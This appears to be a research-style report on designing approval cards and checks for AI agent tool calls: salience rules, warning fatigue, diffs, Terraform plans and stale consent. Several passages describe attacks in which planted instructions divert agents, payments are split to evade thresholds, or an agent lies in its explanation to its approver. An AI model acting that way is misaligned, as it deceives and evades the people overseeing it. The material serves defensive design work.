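Li and colleagues also ran a study in which 16 participants chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when it came with a boundary as when it covered a whole tool. People seem to use narrow options when they have them. But the participants also granted more standing permissions, and how often they chose an option doesn't show whether they chose the right boundary.

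A standing permission also makes a careless approval more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack that tries to reach a new recipient under an earlier approval. Offering a limited standing permission cut the attack's success rate from 0.20 to 0.00 when the simulated approver read the main fields. When the approver instead approved 30% of requests unread, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

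### Conditions that code can check

A salience rule should be a condition on data that the gateway already has. Words like "suspicious" or "unusual" are no use to a renderer until someone defines them. These five conditions cover most of the cases above:

| Condition | Data the code needs | Mark on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient is not in the user's history | Log of executed calls | "First email to this address" |
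| Amount, or total over a period, exceeds a limit | Amount, currency, log | "Above EUR 500" |
| The action belongs to an irreversible class | The tool's entry in a configuration file | "Cannot be undone" |
| New audience \ old audience is not empty | Current access list | "Adds 212 people" |
| Number of items exceeds a limit | The call's arguments | "Deletes 340 files" |

A tester can check the limits with calls just below and just above them. Rules that use history complicate the promise that the same call always gives the same screen, because Tom's email to Northmere has a mark on Monday and none on Tuesday. The gateway should save the approval together with the facts it used to apply the rules, or an investigator won't be able to reproduce the card later.

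ASU uses similar conditions to decide whether to involve a person at all. Its policy can require approval for a first-time recipient, an amount over a threshold, a destructive class of action, or a call that the agent reports was not requested by a user. The policy also adds up a user's recent actions. By default, it requires new approval when these reach five non-read actions or 200 US dollars within 600 seconds, even if a standing permission covers the call. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, this rule cut the share of large payments that got through by being split into small ones from 100% to 0%.

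The thresholds are in a file on the gateway, where the agent can't change them. Whoever runs the gateway sets them or keeps the defaults. Kodathala and colleagues offer no evidence that 200 dollars is the right figure, and a business that pays suppliers all day would reach it constantly. ConLeash leaves more to the user and turns each answer to a prompt into a reusable rule. The user can also set prohibitions that no later approval can override, such as never sending project files outside the company.

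Limits that fit one person's work should produce fewer pointless marks, but a tired reviewer has the most reason to raise those limits. A sensible compromise is for the organization to set a maximum limit and let each user choose a lower one.

### What the card may leave out or shorten

If an approval screen highlights a few fields, it could perhaps leave out the others. European payment rules partly support this, since they require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and they tie the authentication code to both. Those two fields cover most of what matters in a bank transfer.

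Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent approval screen that shows only the payee and amount. They used 609 pairs of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to divert an agent from a user's task. The gateway still bound every argument, so only the display differed. With the short screen, 20% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 6% with the full card. The researchers attribute the difference to the short screen leaving out an email's subject, its body and any extra recipient.

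This test used a simulated approver instead of people. The approver compared the title, targets, amounts, recipients and risk notes with what the task called for. It missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed, such as 20% for a change before the @ in an address and 5% for a plainly different host. Since it didn't read long text, the extra recipients probably account for more of the gap than the missing body does.

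The result also depends on the type of approver. In a version of the test where the agent lied in its explanation, an approver that compared everything perfectly let through 5% of attacks with the short screen and 3% with the full card. An approver that believed any explanation it saw let through 18% with the short screen and 54% with the full card, because only the full card included an explanation. Removing the explanation cut the full card's figure to 5%. The test is a reason to keep all the fields on the card, but readers shouldn't expect its exact numbers to hold for human reviewers.

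The card can shorten long text, such as an email body, a document or a database query, if the full text is one tap away. It should show addresses, hosts, account identifiers, amounts and scopes in full, because a few characters there can change who receives something or how much. If one of these values is too wide for the screen, the renderer can wrap it onto a second line.

When the renderer shortens a field, it must show a notice such as "first 80 of 3,000 words shown", or Tom may think he has read the whole value. The notice should be outside the quotation marks around the value, so that he can tell it from an ellipsis the agent typed. The length limit should be longer than an ordinary message, or the notice will appear on almost every card.

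### What studies of permission screens and warnings found

Reviewers have limited attention for marks of any kind, and the best evidence comes from phones and browsers. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory study. At the time, Android showed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. In both groups, 17% looked at the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant, and 42% of laboratory participants didn't know that the page listed permissions.

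Part of the problem was that Android printed a broad category in large type and the specific permission in small type. The permission that let an app place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents chose the correct meaning, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. In the laboratory, 29% of participants' descriptions were too broad, and the category headings could explain all but three of these. The largest text on an approval card should therefore state the specific change, such as "adds write access to 12,000 files", and not just a category such as "Sharing" or "Permissions".

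Felt and colleagues recommend describing risks instead of technical resources and hiding permissions that carry no clear risk. On an approval card, that advice is better suited to deciding which fields to mark than which to show. For example, an ordinary attachment needs no warning, but the card should still list it.

Warnings can work, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings that people met in their normal browsing. They measured how often users went on to the site anyway:

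| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing attempt | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The pattern probably arose partly because malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while identity warnings often came from harmless mistakes in a site's configuration. Chrome repeated the identity warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue. Akhawe and Felt suggest that fatigue may have contributed to Chrome's high rate, but they couldn't isolate its effect. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

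Extra clicks didn't seem to help much. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an identity warning, and 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. A second "Are you sure?" on an approval card may likewise add little.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three working weeks as they installed and ranked apps on their own phones. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, and tested them on the list beforehand. Although the students knew the rule and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, the share of dangerous requests they refused fell from 87% to 64%.

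About half of these students saw warnings that kept changing in colour, symbol or animation, and their refusals fell more slowly. *Tuning out security warnings*, an article from Temple University's Fox School, reports final refusal rates of nearly 80% for the changing warnings and 55% for the static ones. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 0.973 for static designs and 0.988 for changing ones. After 71 warnings, roughly the average number per student, the odds would fall to 15% of their starting value for static designs and 43% for changing ones, leaving aside some recovery after a day's rest.

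Habituation can also make people miss a change in content. In an earlier online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. A reviewer who has approved nineteen similar emails may likewise miss an extra recipient on the twentieth.

### How many marks a card can carry

None of these studies counted marks on an approval card, so they don't give a maximum. They do suggest that a mark needs to be rare on harmless calls, and some arithmetic shows how rare. A mark's value depends on the ratio

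share of harmful calls with the mark ÷ share of harmless calls with the mark

If 95% of Tom's harmless emails go to external addresses, the ratio for "external" can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so the mark is nearly useless. If "first email" appears on 80% of harmful calls and 5% of harmless ones, its ratio is 16, which is very good. But if only one call in a thousand is harmful, only about one in 63 marked calls will be harmful, and Tom will still learn from experience that marked calls are usually harmless.

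Adding rules increases the share of harmless calls that get marked. With five independent rules that each mark 10% of harmless calls, 41% of those calls will have at least one mark. If each rule marks only 2%, the figure is about 10%. A designer can therefore use several rules with strict thresholds, or one or two with loose ones. It also seems wise to put only the most serious mark in the card's title and the others beside their fields.

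Changing the card's appearance, as Vance and colleagues did, might slow habituation, but it is hard to combine with a structured display, because reviewers compare cards faster when each field keeps its place, and the same call should give the same screen. A designer could vary only the colour or symbol and derive the choice from the call's digest, so that the same call would still give the same screen. Vance and colleagues tested app permissions, so it is unclear how well varying the appearance would work on approval cards.

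The other way to save attention is to ask for fewer approvals. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next one. When the gateway asked about everything, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees gave 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the gateway no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so an operator would need to measure their own reviewers' fatigue before choosing one.

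## How does a diff serve as an approval display, and where does it fail?

Rules for emphasis work well on calls with a handful of short fields. A call that edits a file is harder to display because one of its fields may contain the whole new file. Suppose an agent that maintains a shop's settings proposes raising the largest refund the shop issues automatically. Its call contains a path and eight lines of text. A card could print all eight lines exactly, but only a diff would show which of them are new.

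### Finding the shortest edit

The old settings file looks like this:

```yaml
currency: EUR
refund_window_days: 30
refund_account: main
refund_limit: 100
notify: finance-team
log_level: info
retries: 3
second_approval: required
```

The new file has 1000 in the fourth line and is otherwise the same.

A line diff treats each file as a sequence of lines and looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of lines that occurs in both files in the same order, with or without gaps. Here it has seven lines. Any other line in the old file counts as deleted, and any other line in the new file as inserted. Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, gives the number of edits as

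D = N + M − 2L

where N and M are the lengths of the two files and L is the length of the common subsequence. For the settings file, D = 8 + 8 − 14 = 2, one deletion and one insertion.

Myers's algorithm, the default in the version-control program Git, treats the problem as a search for a route through a grid. The route starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (8, 8), where the first number counts lines used from the old file and the second counts lines used from the new one. A step to the right deletes an old line, and a step down inserts a new one. A diagonal step keeps a line and costs nothing, but it is possible only where the two lines match. The algorithm works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two:

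1. With no edits, the first three lines match, so the route reaches (3, 3).
2. With one edit, deleting `refund_limit: 100` leads to (4, 3) and inserting `refund_limit: 1000` leads to (3, 4). The next lines don't match in either position.
3. With two edits, the route reaches (4, 4). The last four lines match, so it continues to (8, 8) and the search ends.

The algorithm tries shorter lists of edits before longer ones, so the first list that turns the old file into the new one is the shortest possible. Its running time grows with the size of the files times the number of edits, so small changes to long files are quick to compute.

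The same change can have more than one shortest diff. In Myers's example, a diff that turns `abcabba` into `cbabac` can keep either `caba` or `baba`. Both choices need five edits, but they mark different letters as changed. Git offers three alternatives to its default algorithm. An approval renderer should therefore always use the same diff algorithm and settings, or the same edit could produce different screens.

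### Hunks and context

Most tools print the result in the unified format:

```diff
--- a/refunds.yaml
+++ b/refunds.yaml
@@ -1,7 +1,7 @@
 currency: EUR
 refund_window_days: 30
 refund_account: main
-refund_limit: 100
+refund_limit: 1000
 notify: finance-team
 log_level: info
 retries: 3
```

A minus marks a deleted line, and a plus marks an inserted one. The line with the @ signs introduces a hunk, one area where the files differ, and gives its position. This hunk covers seven lines in each version, starting at line 1. The unmarked lines are context. The default is three on each side of a change, according to *Unified Format*, a page in GNU's manual for its widely used diff program.

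The two marked lines contain 35 characters, and the whole change is one zero. A renderer that coloured only the new character would draw attention to the right place, but a single coloured zero is easy to miss. It seems better to highlight the whole value. Since this file consists of named settings, code can also read them and print the change as a field:

```text
refund_limit    100 → 1000    (10 times the old value)
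```

The diff leaves out `second_approval: required`, which is four lines below the change. A reviewer deciding whether 1,000 euros is safe would probably want to know about it. The format selects context by distance from the change, so the renderer might as well show a short settings file in full.

### What a diff guarantees

A complete diff comes with a precise guarantee. If you apply it to the stated base version, you get exactly the new version:

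apply(base, diff) = new version

This holds only if the renderer shows every difference. For instance, many tools can ignore changes in spacing, which shortens the diff but breaks the guarantee.

A diff doesn't show what the change will do. For example, it doesn't show whether the shop's software reads 1000 as euros or cents, or whether another file overrides the setting. *Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (2022) describes a Java tool that runs both versions of the code and adds differences in variables and return values to the diff. This can reveal effects that the text doesn't show, but only for the cases the run covers.

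The base can also change while the reviewer is reading. Suppose a colleague switches `second_approval` to `off`. The program `patch`, which applies diffs, can handle a changed file by searching for the context lines, as GNU explains. Here every line of the hunk still matches, so `patch` would produce a file with a limit of 1,000 euros and no second approval, a combination nobody reviewed. If the runtime instead wrote the complete new file it had stored, it would silently undo the colleague's change.

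To prevent both outcomes, the runtime can store a hash of the base version with the approval and check it just before writing. If the file has changed, the runtime computes a new diff and requests approval again. Checking the whole code repository would be safer but could repeatedly invalidate approvals. Checking only the edited files invalidates fewer approvals but misses changes elsewhere that affect the same behaviour.

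### Moved blocks and reformatting

A line diff shows only deletions and insertions, so a block of code that moves appears as deleted in one place and inserted in another. The reviewer has to compare the two copies to find out whether the code also changed. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer moved a three-line block under one condition and copied it under another. Git shows 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones.

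Lu and colleagues built a tool that recognises such moves and copies, as well as updated, split or merged lines. It starts from Git's output, lists the possible pairings of old and new text, and selects a set that keeps the list of edits short.

GumTree and difftastic instead parse each version of the code into a syntax tree, in which a file contains functions and functions contain statements, and compare the trees. GumTree first pairs identical parts from the top down, then uses those pairs to match the parts around them. Spreading one statement over three lines doesn't change the tree, so such reformatting doesn't appear in the list of edits.

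Hiding formatting changes makes reformatted code much easier to review, but two different new files can then look the same on screen. A count such as "formatting also changed on 212 lines", with a link to the plain diff, would show the reviewer that more had changed. The runtime can also run the project's formatter on the old file. If the output matches the new file byte for byte, the card can label the edit as pure reformatting. If it doesn't, a diff between that output and the new file shows the remaining edits.

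To compare the formats, Lu and colleagues asked ten raters, half of them engineers from industry, to score six tools' output on 300 real code changes. Each rater saw 60 changes, and two raters scored each one, from 1 to 6. The researchers also counted edits on a larger set of 2,244 changes:

| Tool | Method | Average score | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDiff | Lines and blocks | 5.73 | 9.2 |
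| ldiff | Lines, with updates and moves | 5.04 | 12.9 |
| Git diff | Lines | 4.61 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Language model | 4.13 | 10.3 |
| GumTree | Syntax tree | 4.09 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Language model | 1.53 | 9.1 |

GumTree needed the fewest edits, but raters preferred plain Git. Three of the five industry engineers found GumTree's output hard to understand. Lu and colleagues note that GumTree did better in an earlier study, and suggest this may be because that study's raters were all researchers and its changes were simpler. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) points out that syntax-tree tools can also describe edits that differ from those the author made.

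BDiff led Git by 1.15 points on changes with moved or copied blocks and by 1.09 on the others, so its handling of those blocks explains little of the lead. Its ability to recognise an updated line as an update probably explains more. However, the researchers were testing their own tool, and raters judged how good the output looked, so the study doesn't show whether any format helps reviewers catch more bad changes.

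The two language models missed edits and gave wrong line numbers. GPT-5-mini also took 38 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for Git. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but code can compute a diff exactly, so there is little reason to use a model for it.

Labels such as "moved" need some care even when code produces them. On 3,000 files with random edits, BDiff identified 95% of all edits but only about 83% of moves and copies. A renderer should write "moved, otherwise unchanged" only after comparing the two blocks. It should also show any new indentation, because indentation in Python determines which condition a line depends on.

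### Prose, generated files and other hard cases

Many writers type a paragraph as one long line, so changing a single word makes a line diff print the whole paragraph twice. The same algorithm works on words:

> The customer pays within ~~30~~ **60** days of delivery.

Tracked changes in a word processor look like a diff, but they usually come from a record of the editing session. If someone turned tracking off for one edit, that edit isn't marked. An approval screen should therefore compare the two stored versions itself.

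Lock files list the exact version and source of every package a software project uses, so adding one package can change thousands of lines. Code can parse the old and new files and print "1 package from a new source, 2 added, 31 updated", with the new source first. For other generated files, the runtime can rerun the generator on its inputs and compare the output with the agent's version. If they match, the reviewer only has to read the inputs. If the runtime can't make this comparison, the card should mark the file as unverified, because a reviewer may assume that a collapsed file is harmless.

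For binary files, an ordinary diff shows only that the two versions differ. If Tom's agent edits `september.xlsx`, code can read the cells and list the ones that changed, including any formula that was replaced with a fixed number. For an unfamiliar format, the card can still show the file's type, its size before and after, and a warning that the contents can't be displayed.

A diff can also show a deleted line and an inserted line that look identical because they differ only in something such as a tab, a trailing space, a line ending or an invisible character. ASU's rule of printing such characters as visible codes works here, and it should apply to context lines too. If an editor has changed every line ending in a 400-line file, a computed count of the changes is easier to read than 400 pairs of identical-looking lines.

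### Infrastructure plans

Terraform is a program that creates servers, databases and networks from configuration files. Before changing anything, its `terraform plan` command compares the files with its record of what exists and lists the actions it would take. Suppose an agent turns on encryption for a shop's orders database. A line diff of the configuration would show `false` becoming `true`. The plan, shortened here, shows much more:

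```text
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The cloud provider can't turn on encryption for this kind of database while it exists, so Terraform would destroy it and create another. Unless someone restores a backup, the new database will be empty. Each kind of action has its own mark:

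| Mark | Action |
|---|---|
| `+` | Create |
| `~` | Change in place |
| `-` | Destroy |
| `-/+` | Replace: destroy, then create |

These marks make changes stand out in every field without anyone having to configure them. The last line totals the actions, counting each replacement once under "add" and once under "destroy". A reviewer who looks only for changes to existing databases would read "0 to change" and could miss a replacement, so an approval card should put the number destroyed in its title and name each resource.

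Terraform can save a plan and run it later, but it won't run the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since. This gives the same protection as checking the hash of a file's base version. Terraform prints "known after apply" for values it can't determine until the plan runs. The plan also covers only what Terraform manages, so it won't list a reporting job that stops working when the old database disappears.

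### How size and order affect reviewers

Evidence on how people read diffs comes mostly from code review, where programmers check a colleague's proposed changes, called a pull request. Popular tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's place in the list matters by having 106 participants review five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a different defect, and about half the participants saw those two files in the opposite order.

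Participants found one defect, an unhandled boundary case, more often when its file came first (34 of 56, or 61%) than when it came last (18 of 50, or 36%). For the other defect, a missing `break` statement, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Even so, about three quarters said afterwards that a defect's position hadn't affected whether they found it.

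Five short files are a small change, and reviewers are less likely to comment on any given file in a larger one. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found that, across 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects, each additional file was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. If that effect compounds, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. Files listed first later appeared in bug fixes 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files listed thirtieth.

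That difference is modest, and rates above 50% suggest that the measure picks up many bugs unrelated to the review. Files with comments were also no less likely to need a later fix, so comments are a poor sign that a review has prevented anything. Risk was lowest for changes of around ten files and higher for both smaller and larger ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, but the pattern could also arise because different kinds of work tend to produce changes of different sizes.

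Alphabetical order seems hard to defend for an approval screen, because in a 30-file change it would put `refunds.yaml` after everything in `docs/` and `images/`. Fixed code can instead put files that match a salience rule first, such as settings, access lists and payment code, and generated files last. Many reviewers already choose their own order. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% departed from alphabetical order, often starting with large diffs or tests.

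### Large changes written by agents

Agents tend to make larger changes than people. In a sample from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), 34% of commits (saved sets of changes) by the agent OpenHands added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of commits by people.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company as the AI-written share of its pull requests rose from almost none to about 90%. After the company set a target of doubling its output, the median AI-written request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%.

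The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, so the skipped reviews may have mattered little. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how maintainable the code is.

Developers report the same pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses. Different groups were asked different questions. Among those asked, 47% said they had to review a change that was too large at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. Asked what had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 60% said oversized changes had become more common and 13% said less common. Respondents also reported that change descriptions lacked context less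 often, but that developers were more often unable to explain their own changes.

Records from public repositories show a similar pattern, though they are incomplete. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024, on both human-written and AI-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human review for 84.0% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. People may put in more effort when they do take part, since *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that discussions of AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds.

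An approval system can refuse a diff above a set size and have the agent split it, an option most code reviewers lack. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed that reviewers already break up complex changes for themselves. But splitting creates more approval prompts, and a reviewer who sees only one part may approve a change that is harmful when combined with the next. A sensible split would group changes by purpose and include an overview of all the parts, instead of cutting every 200 lines.

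Even a short diff omits how the agent arrived at the change, including failed tests and assumptions it never checked. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that history helps reviewers. Language models reviewed 339 agent-written changes, and the researchers counted how many of 882 known concerns the models raised. A model had generated those concerns by comparing each change with a reference solution.

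| What the reviewing model received | Concerns found |
|---|---|
| Diff and repository | 23.0% |
| The same, plus the agent's full history | 25.9% |
| The same, plus a map of the history with links to evidence | 30.4% |

In one case, the agent wrote that its new code would still respect other developers' custom settings. The reviewing model tested this claim and found that the code ignored them. The agent's statement was false, but it was useful because it led to the test. It is unclear whether people would benefit as much, since they have less time to read long histories. Even the best arrangement missed about 70% of the concerns.

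Counts that code computes from a diff can help reviewers decide where to spend their time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that used cues such as file types and the size of the change to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most effort to review. Given a random pair of one high-effort and one low-effort request, the model ranked them correctly 96% of the time. Reviewing the top 20% of its ranking would cover 69% of the high-effort requests. But a change that takes little effort to review can still be risky. The change to the refund limit touches one line in one file, so a ranking by effort would probably put it near the bottom, and only a rule about that field would bring it to a reviewer's attention.

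## When does an accurate display of the call misstate what will happen?

The refund diff was exact, but it showed only a file's text, and the reviewer still had to work out what the shop's software would do with it. Similarly, a card can show all of a tool call's arguments correctly, and the runtime can execute exactly the call the reviewer approved, yet the result can be something the reviewer never agreed to.

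### Twelve records, then four thousand

Suppose an agent is tidying the shop's customer database and proposes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_records",
  "arguments": {
    "table": "customers",
    "filter": "status = 'inactive'"
  }
}
```

At two in the afternoon, 12 customers are marked inactive. Nadia, who manages the shop, knows these accounts are closed and approves the call to delete inactive customers' records. The runtime delays large database jobs until night, so the call runs at one in the morning. At midnight, another program marks everyone who hasn't ordered for a year as inactive, and the call then deletes 4,000 records.

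The card was accurate at both times, and the digest matched because the call hadn't changed. What changed was the database. If q is the call and s is the state of the world when it runs, then

effect = E(q, s)

Digest binding keeps q fixed. Nadia approved q with E(q, s₁) in mind, and the runtime produced E(q, s₂).

Qi Zhang's *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026), from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this failure stale consent and lists five sources of it. In Nadia's shop they could look like this:

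| Source of the gap | What the call says | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alias or group address | Send to `sales-team` | Reach 60 people, including some outside the company |
| Default filled in later | Refund order 8812, with no amount given | Refund the whole order instead of one item |
| Pointer to a changeable file | Attach the current price list | Attach a version uploaded after approval |
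| Saved query that runs again | Delete where `status = 'inactive'` | Delete 4,000 records instead of 12 |
| State that moves on | Pay invoice 3307 | Pay it twice, because a colleague has just paid it |

Aliases and defaults can mislead Nadia even if nothing changes after she approves, because she never saw the group's members or the refund amount. The display therefore has to look up what the arguments stand for before she approves. A card shown at two o'clock couldn't have included an invoice payment made at three, so the runtime also has to check again before it acts.

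### Resolve before display

Code can often replace a name with the thing it stands for. It can expand a group address into its members, and it can fill in a missing amount and print "EUR 240.00 (default: whole order)". File links need the same treatment. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Wiz Research on coding agents whose approval dialogs displayed a file link differently from how the approved action resolved it. The rule to draw from this is to resolve before display. The card can keep the original name beside the result:

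```text
File   "q3-report.xlsx"  →  "/finance/payroll/salaries.xlsx"
```

The runtime should then execute the call with the resolved value. If it looks up the link or the group again, the result may differ from the one on the card.

Lecture slides from UT Austin on authorization boundaries give an example of a fully resolved request, in which an agent asks to publish a make-up quiz. The approval object identifies the student by number and includes the opening and closing times with their time zone, a hash of the questions, and two preconditions, that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it isn't published yet. A request to "publish the quiz for students who were absent" would leave most of these details unspecified.

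Sometimes code can't resolve an argument but can still put an outer limit on it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives each tool a footprint, a pattern that names the resources it reads and writes. A tool that updates a calendar event has the footprint `event:{event_id}`, and if the identifier isn't known in advance, a wildcard covering every event replaces it. A renderer could similarly show Nadia's call as "may delete any record in customers". That describes 12 deletions poorly, but it would have warned her that the call itself set no limit.

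### A dry run before approval and a check after it

Zhang's software, EffectGuard, is a wrapper around the agent's tools that works with any model. It handles a risky call in three steps:

1. It performs a dry run, which works out what the call would change without changing it.
2. It asks for approval of the resolved effect.
3. Immediately before execution, it works out the effect again and checks that it still falls within what the person approved.

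For the deletion, a dry run could use the filter as a search and list the records that match. Alternatively, it could carry out the deletion inside a database transaction and then cancel it, which would also reveal records in other tables that the database deletes along with a customer. The card might then read:

```text
DELETE  12 records from "customers"
Selected by     status = 'inactive'
Records         "Brandt & Co", "Larkfield Ltd", 10 more  [show all]
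Also deletes    31 saved delivery addresses
```

The last check asks whether

E(q, s₂) ⊆ E(q, s₁)

If one customer has become active again, the call now affects 11 of the 12 approved records and can go ahead. If it matches 4,000 records, the check fails and Nadia gets a new approval request. A simpler wrapper could tie the approval to a snapshot of the database and refuse to run the call if anything had changed, but it would also block the deletion of the 11 records.

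The subset test can miss harm when one part of an effect is safe only if another part also happens. Suppose a call copies 12 records to an archive and then deletes the originals. If the archive goes offline, only the deletions can run. They are a subset of what Nadia approved, but without the copies they destroy the data. A wrapper should treat the copy and the deletion as one item, so that neither can run without the other.

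Zhang tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid tool proposals from real language models, across four controlled domains and four tool-interface designs. Approving a tool, a session or a set of arguments let through an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of proposals. EffectGuard let through none and blocked no harmless cases. Snapshot locking also prevented every unsafe effect but blocked some harmless calls.

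Approving resolved arguments worked well where Zhang could apply it, which was only 49.0% of cases. It still let through unsafe effects when a call depended on a changeable pointer or a default. So resolving names before display is worth doing, but it can't replace the later check.

These percentages come from test environments where the researcher decides how the state changes between approval and execution, so they don't show how often consent goes stale in an ordinary company. Even within the test, zero failures in 1,377 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.2%. The experiment measures what the wrapper lets through, not whether people understand a list of effects better than a list of arguments.

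Tools that accept a name or query and look it up during execution produced far more opportunities for stale consent than tools that take concrete values. If `delete_records` accepted only a list of record numbers, the agent would have to search first, and its call would contain the 12 numbers. The arguments would then come much closer to describing the effect. The renderer would still have to look up the customers' names, because Nadia can't recognise them by number.

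### What the second check should compare

A check before execution can be too strict as well as too loose. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing to promote a data snapshot after validation. Another program might add an audit note to the snapshot's record or change the validation result to "failed". Both changes raise the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

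The researchers tested several checks on sixteen kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. For each check they tried 1,600 changes that left the operation safe:

| What the runtime compares just before writing | Safe operations blocked |
|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Whether the record's version has changed | 80% |
| Whether the stated safety conditions still hold | 0% |

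All three prevented every unsafe write covered by the stated conditions. The hash check for edited files works like the version check here, so it should be safe but may often trigger another approval request after a harmless change.

Checking conditions avoids those repeated requests, but someone has to write the conditions down. The researchers added five hazards that the stated conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five. For Nadia's deletion, the condition "still inactive" would miss a customer who has just opened a complaint if complaints are in another table. Asking about every change would catch more of these cases but would require many more prompts.

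The check also has to be part of the write. When a program checked first and wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of operations were unsafe, the same as with no check at all. Zheng and colleagues had forced every change into the gap between the two steps, so this is a worst case. A database can close the gap with a single command:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (1042, 1077, ...)   -- the 12 approved records
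  AND status = 'inactive';
```

This command can never delete a thirteenth record, and it skips any customer who has become active again.

The runtime, not the model, should also record the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the version the model had written into its proposal, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions, partly because some models often wrote a different number from the one they had seen. No unsafe changes got through when they used the version the runtime had recorded.

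If another company stores the data, the runtime can't combine the check and the write without that company's help. When authorisation depends on data that can change, *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, requires the service that makes the change to enforce the approved version or hold a lock. *LEANGUARD* (2026) binds the approval to both the call and the revision of the state. If a call's outcome is unknown, for example because the connection dropped, its runtime treats the call as possibly complete and doesn't retry it automatically, which protects Nadia from paying twice on one approval.

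Another approach is to compare the result with the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which checks the changes an operation has made before committing them and letting later work continue. The researchers specified the approved outcomes of twelve business tasks in advance and then introduced faults. EffectMatch rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and fault and let every fault-free run through. Checking the result catches mistakes in the tool's code, which a check of the inputs would miss, but it works only where the runtime can hold back or undo the changes.

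### Shell commands

Database calls at least name a table and a filter. A shell tool typically takes a single text string, which can start any program on the computer. `python3 deploy.py` might copy two files or erase the disk, and a card that quotes the command exactly gives the reviewer almost no information about which it will do.

Weng's prototype decodes commands without running them, and it shows how much careful reading can reveal. Weng tested it on two public collections that other people had compiled. GTFOBins, which catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, yielded 1,330 commands. The other, tldr-pages, has 28,798 examples of normal use from 6,503 tools.

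| What the prototype did | Catalogued abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Asked for approval for another reason | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Let through without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype thus flagged 90.0% of the abuses. However, the "uninspectable" mark was more common on ordinary commands than on abuses, so it gives a reviewer no reason to be suspicious. A stated danger, such as "reads credentials", is more useful. Stated dangers appeared on 405 abuses, and the share of abuses with one was about 3.4 times the share of ordinary commands that needed approval for a reason other than being uninspectable. These comparisons are rough because the two collections cover different tools and some ordinary commands are destructive.

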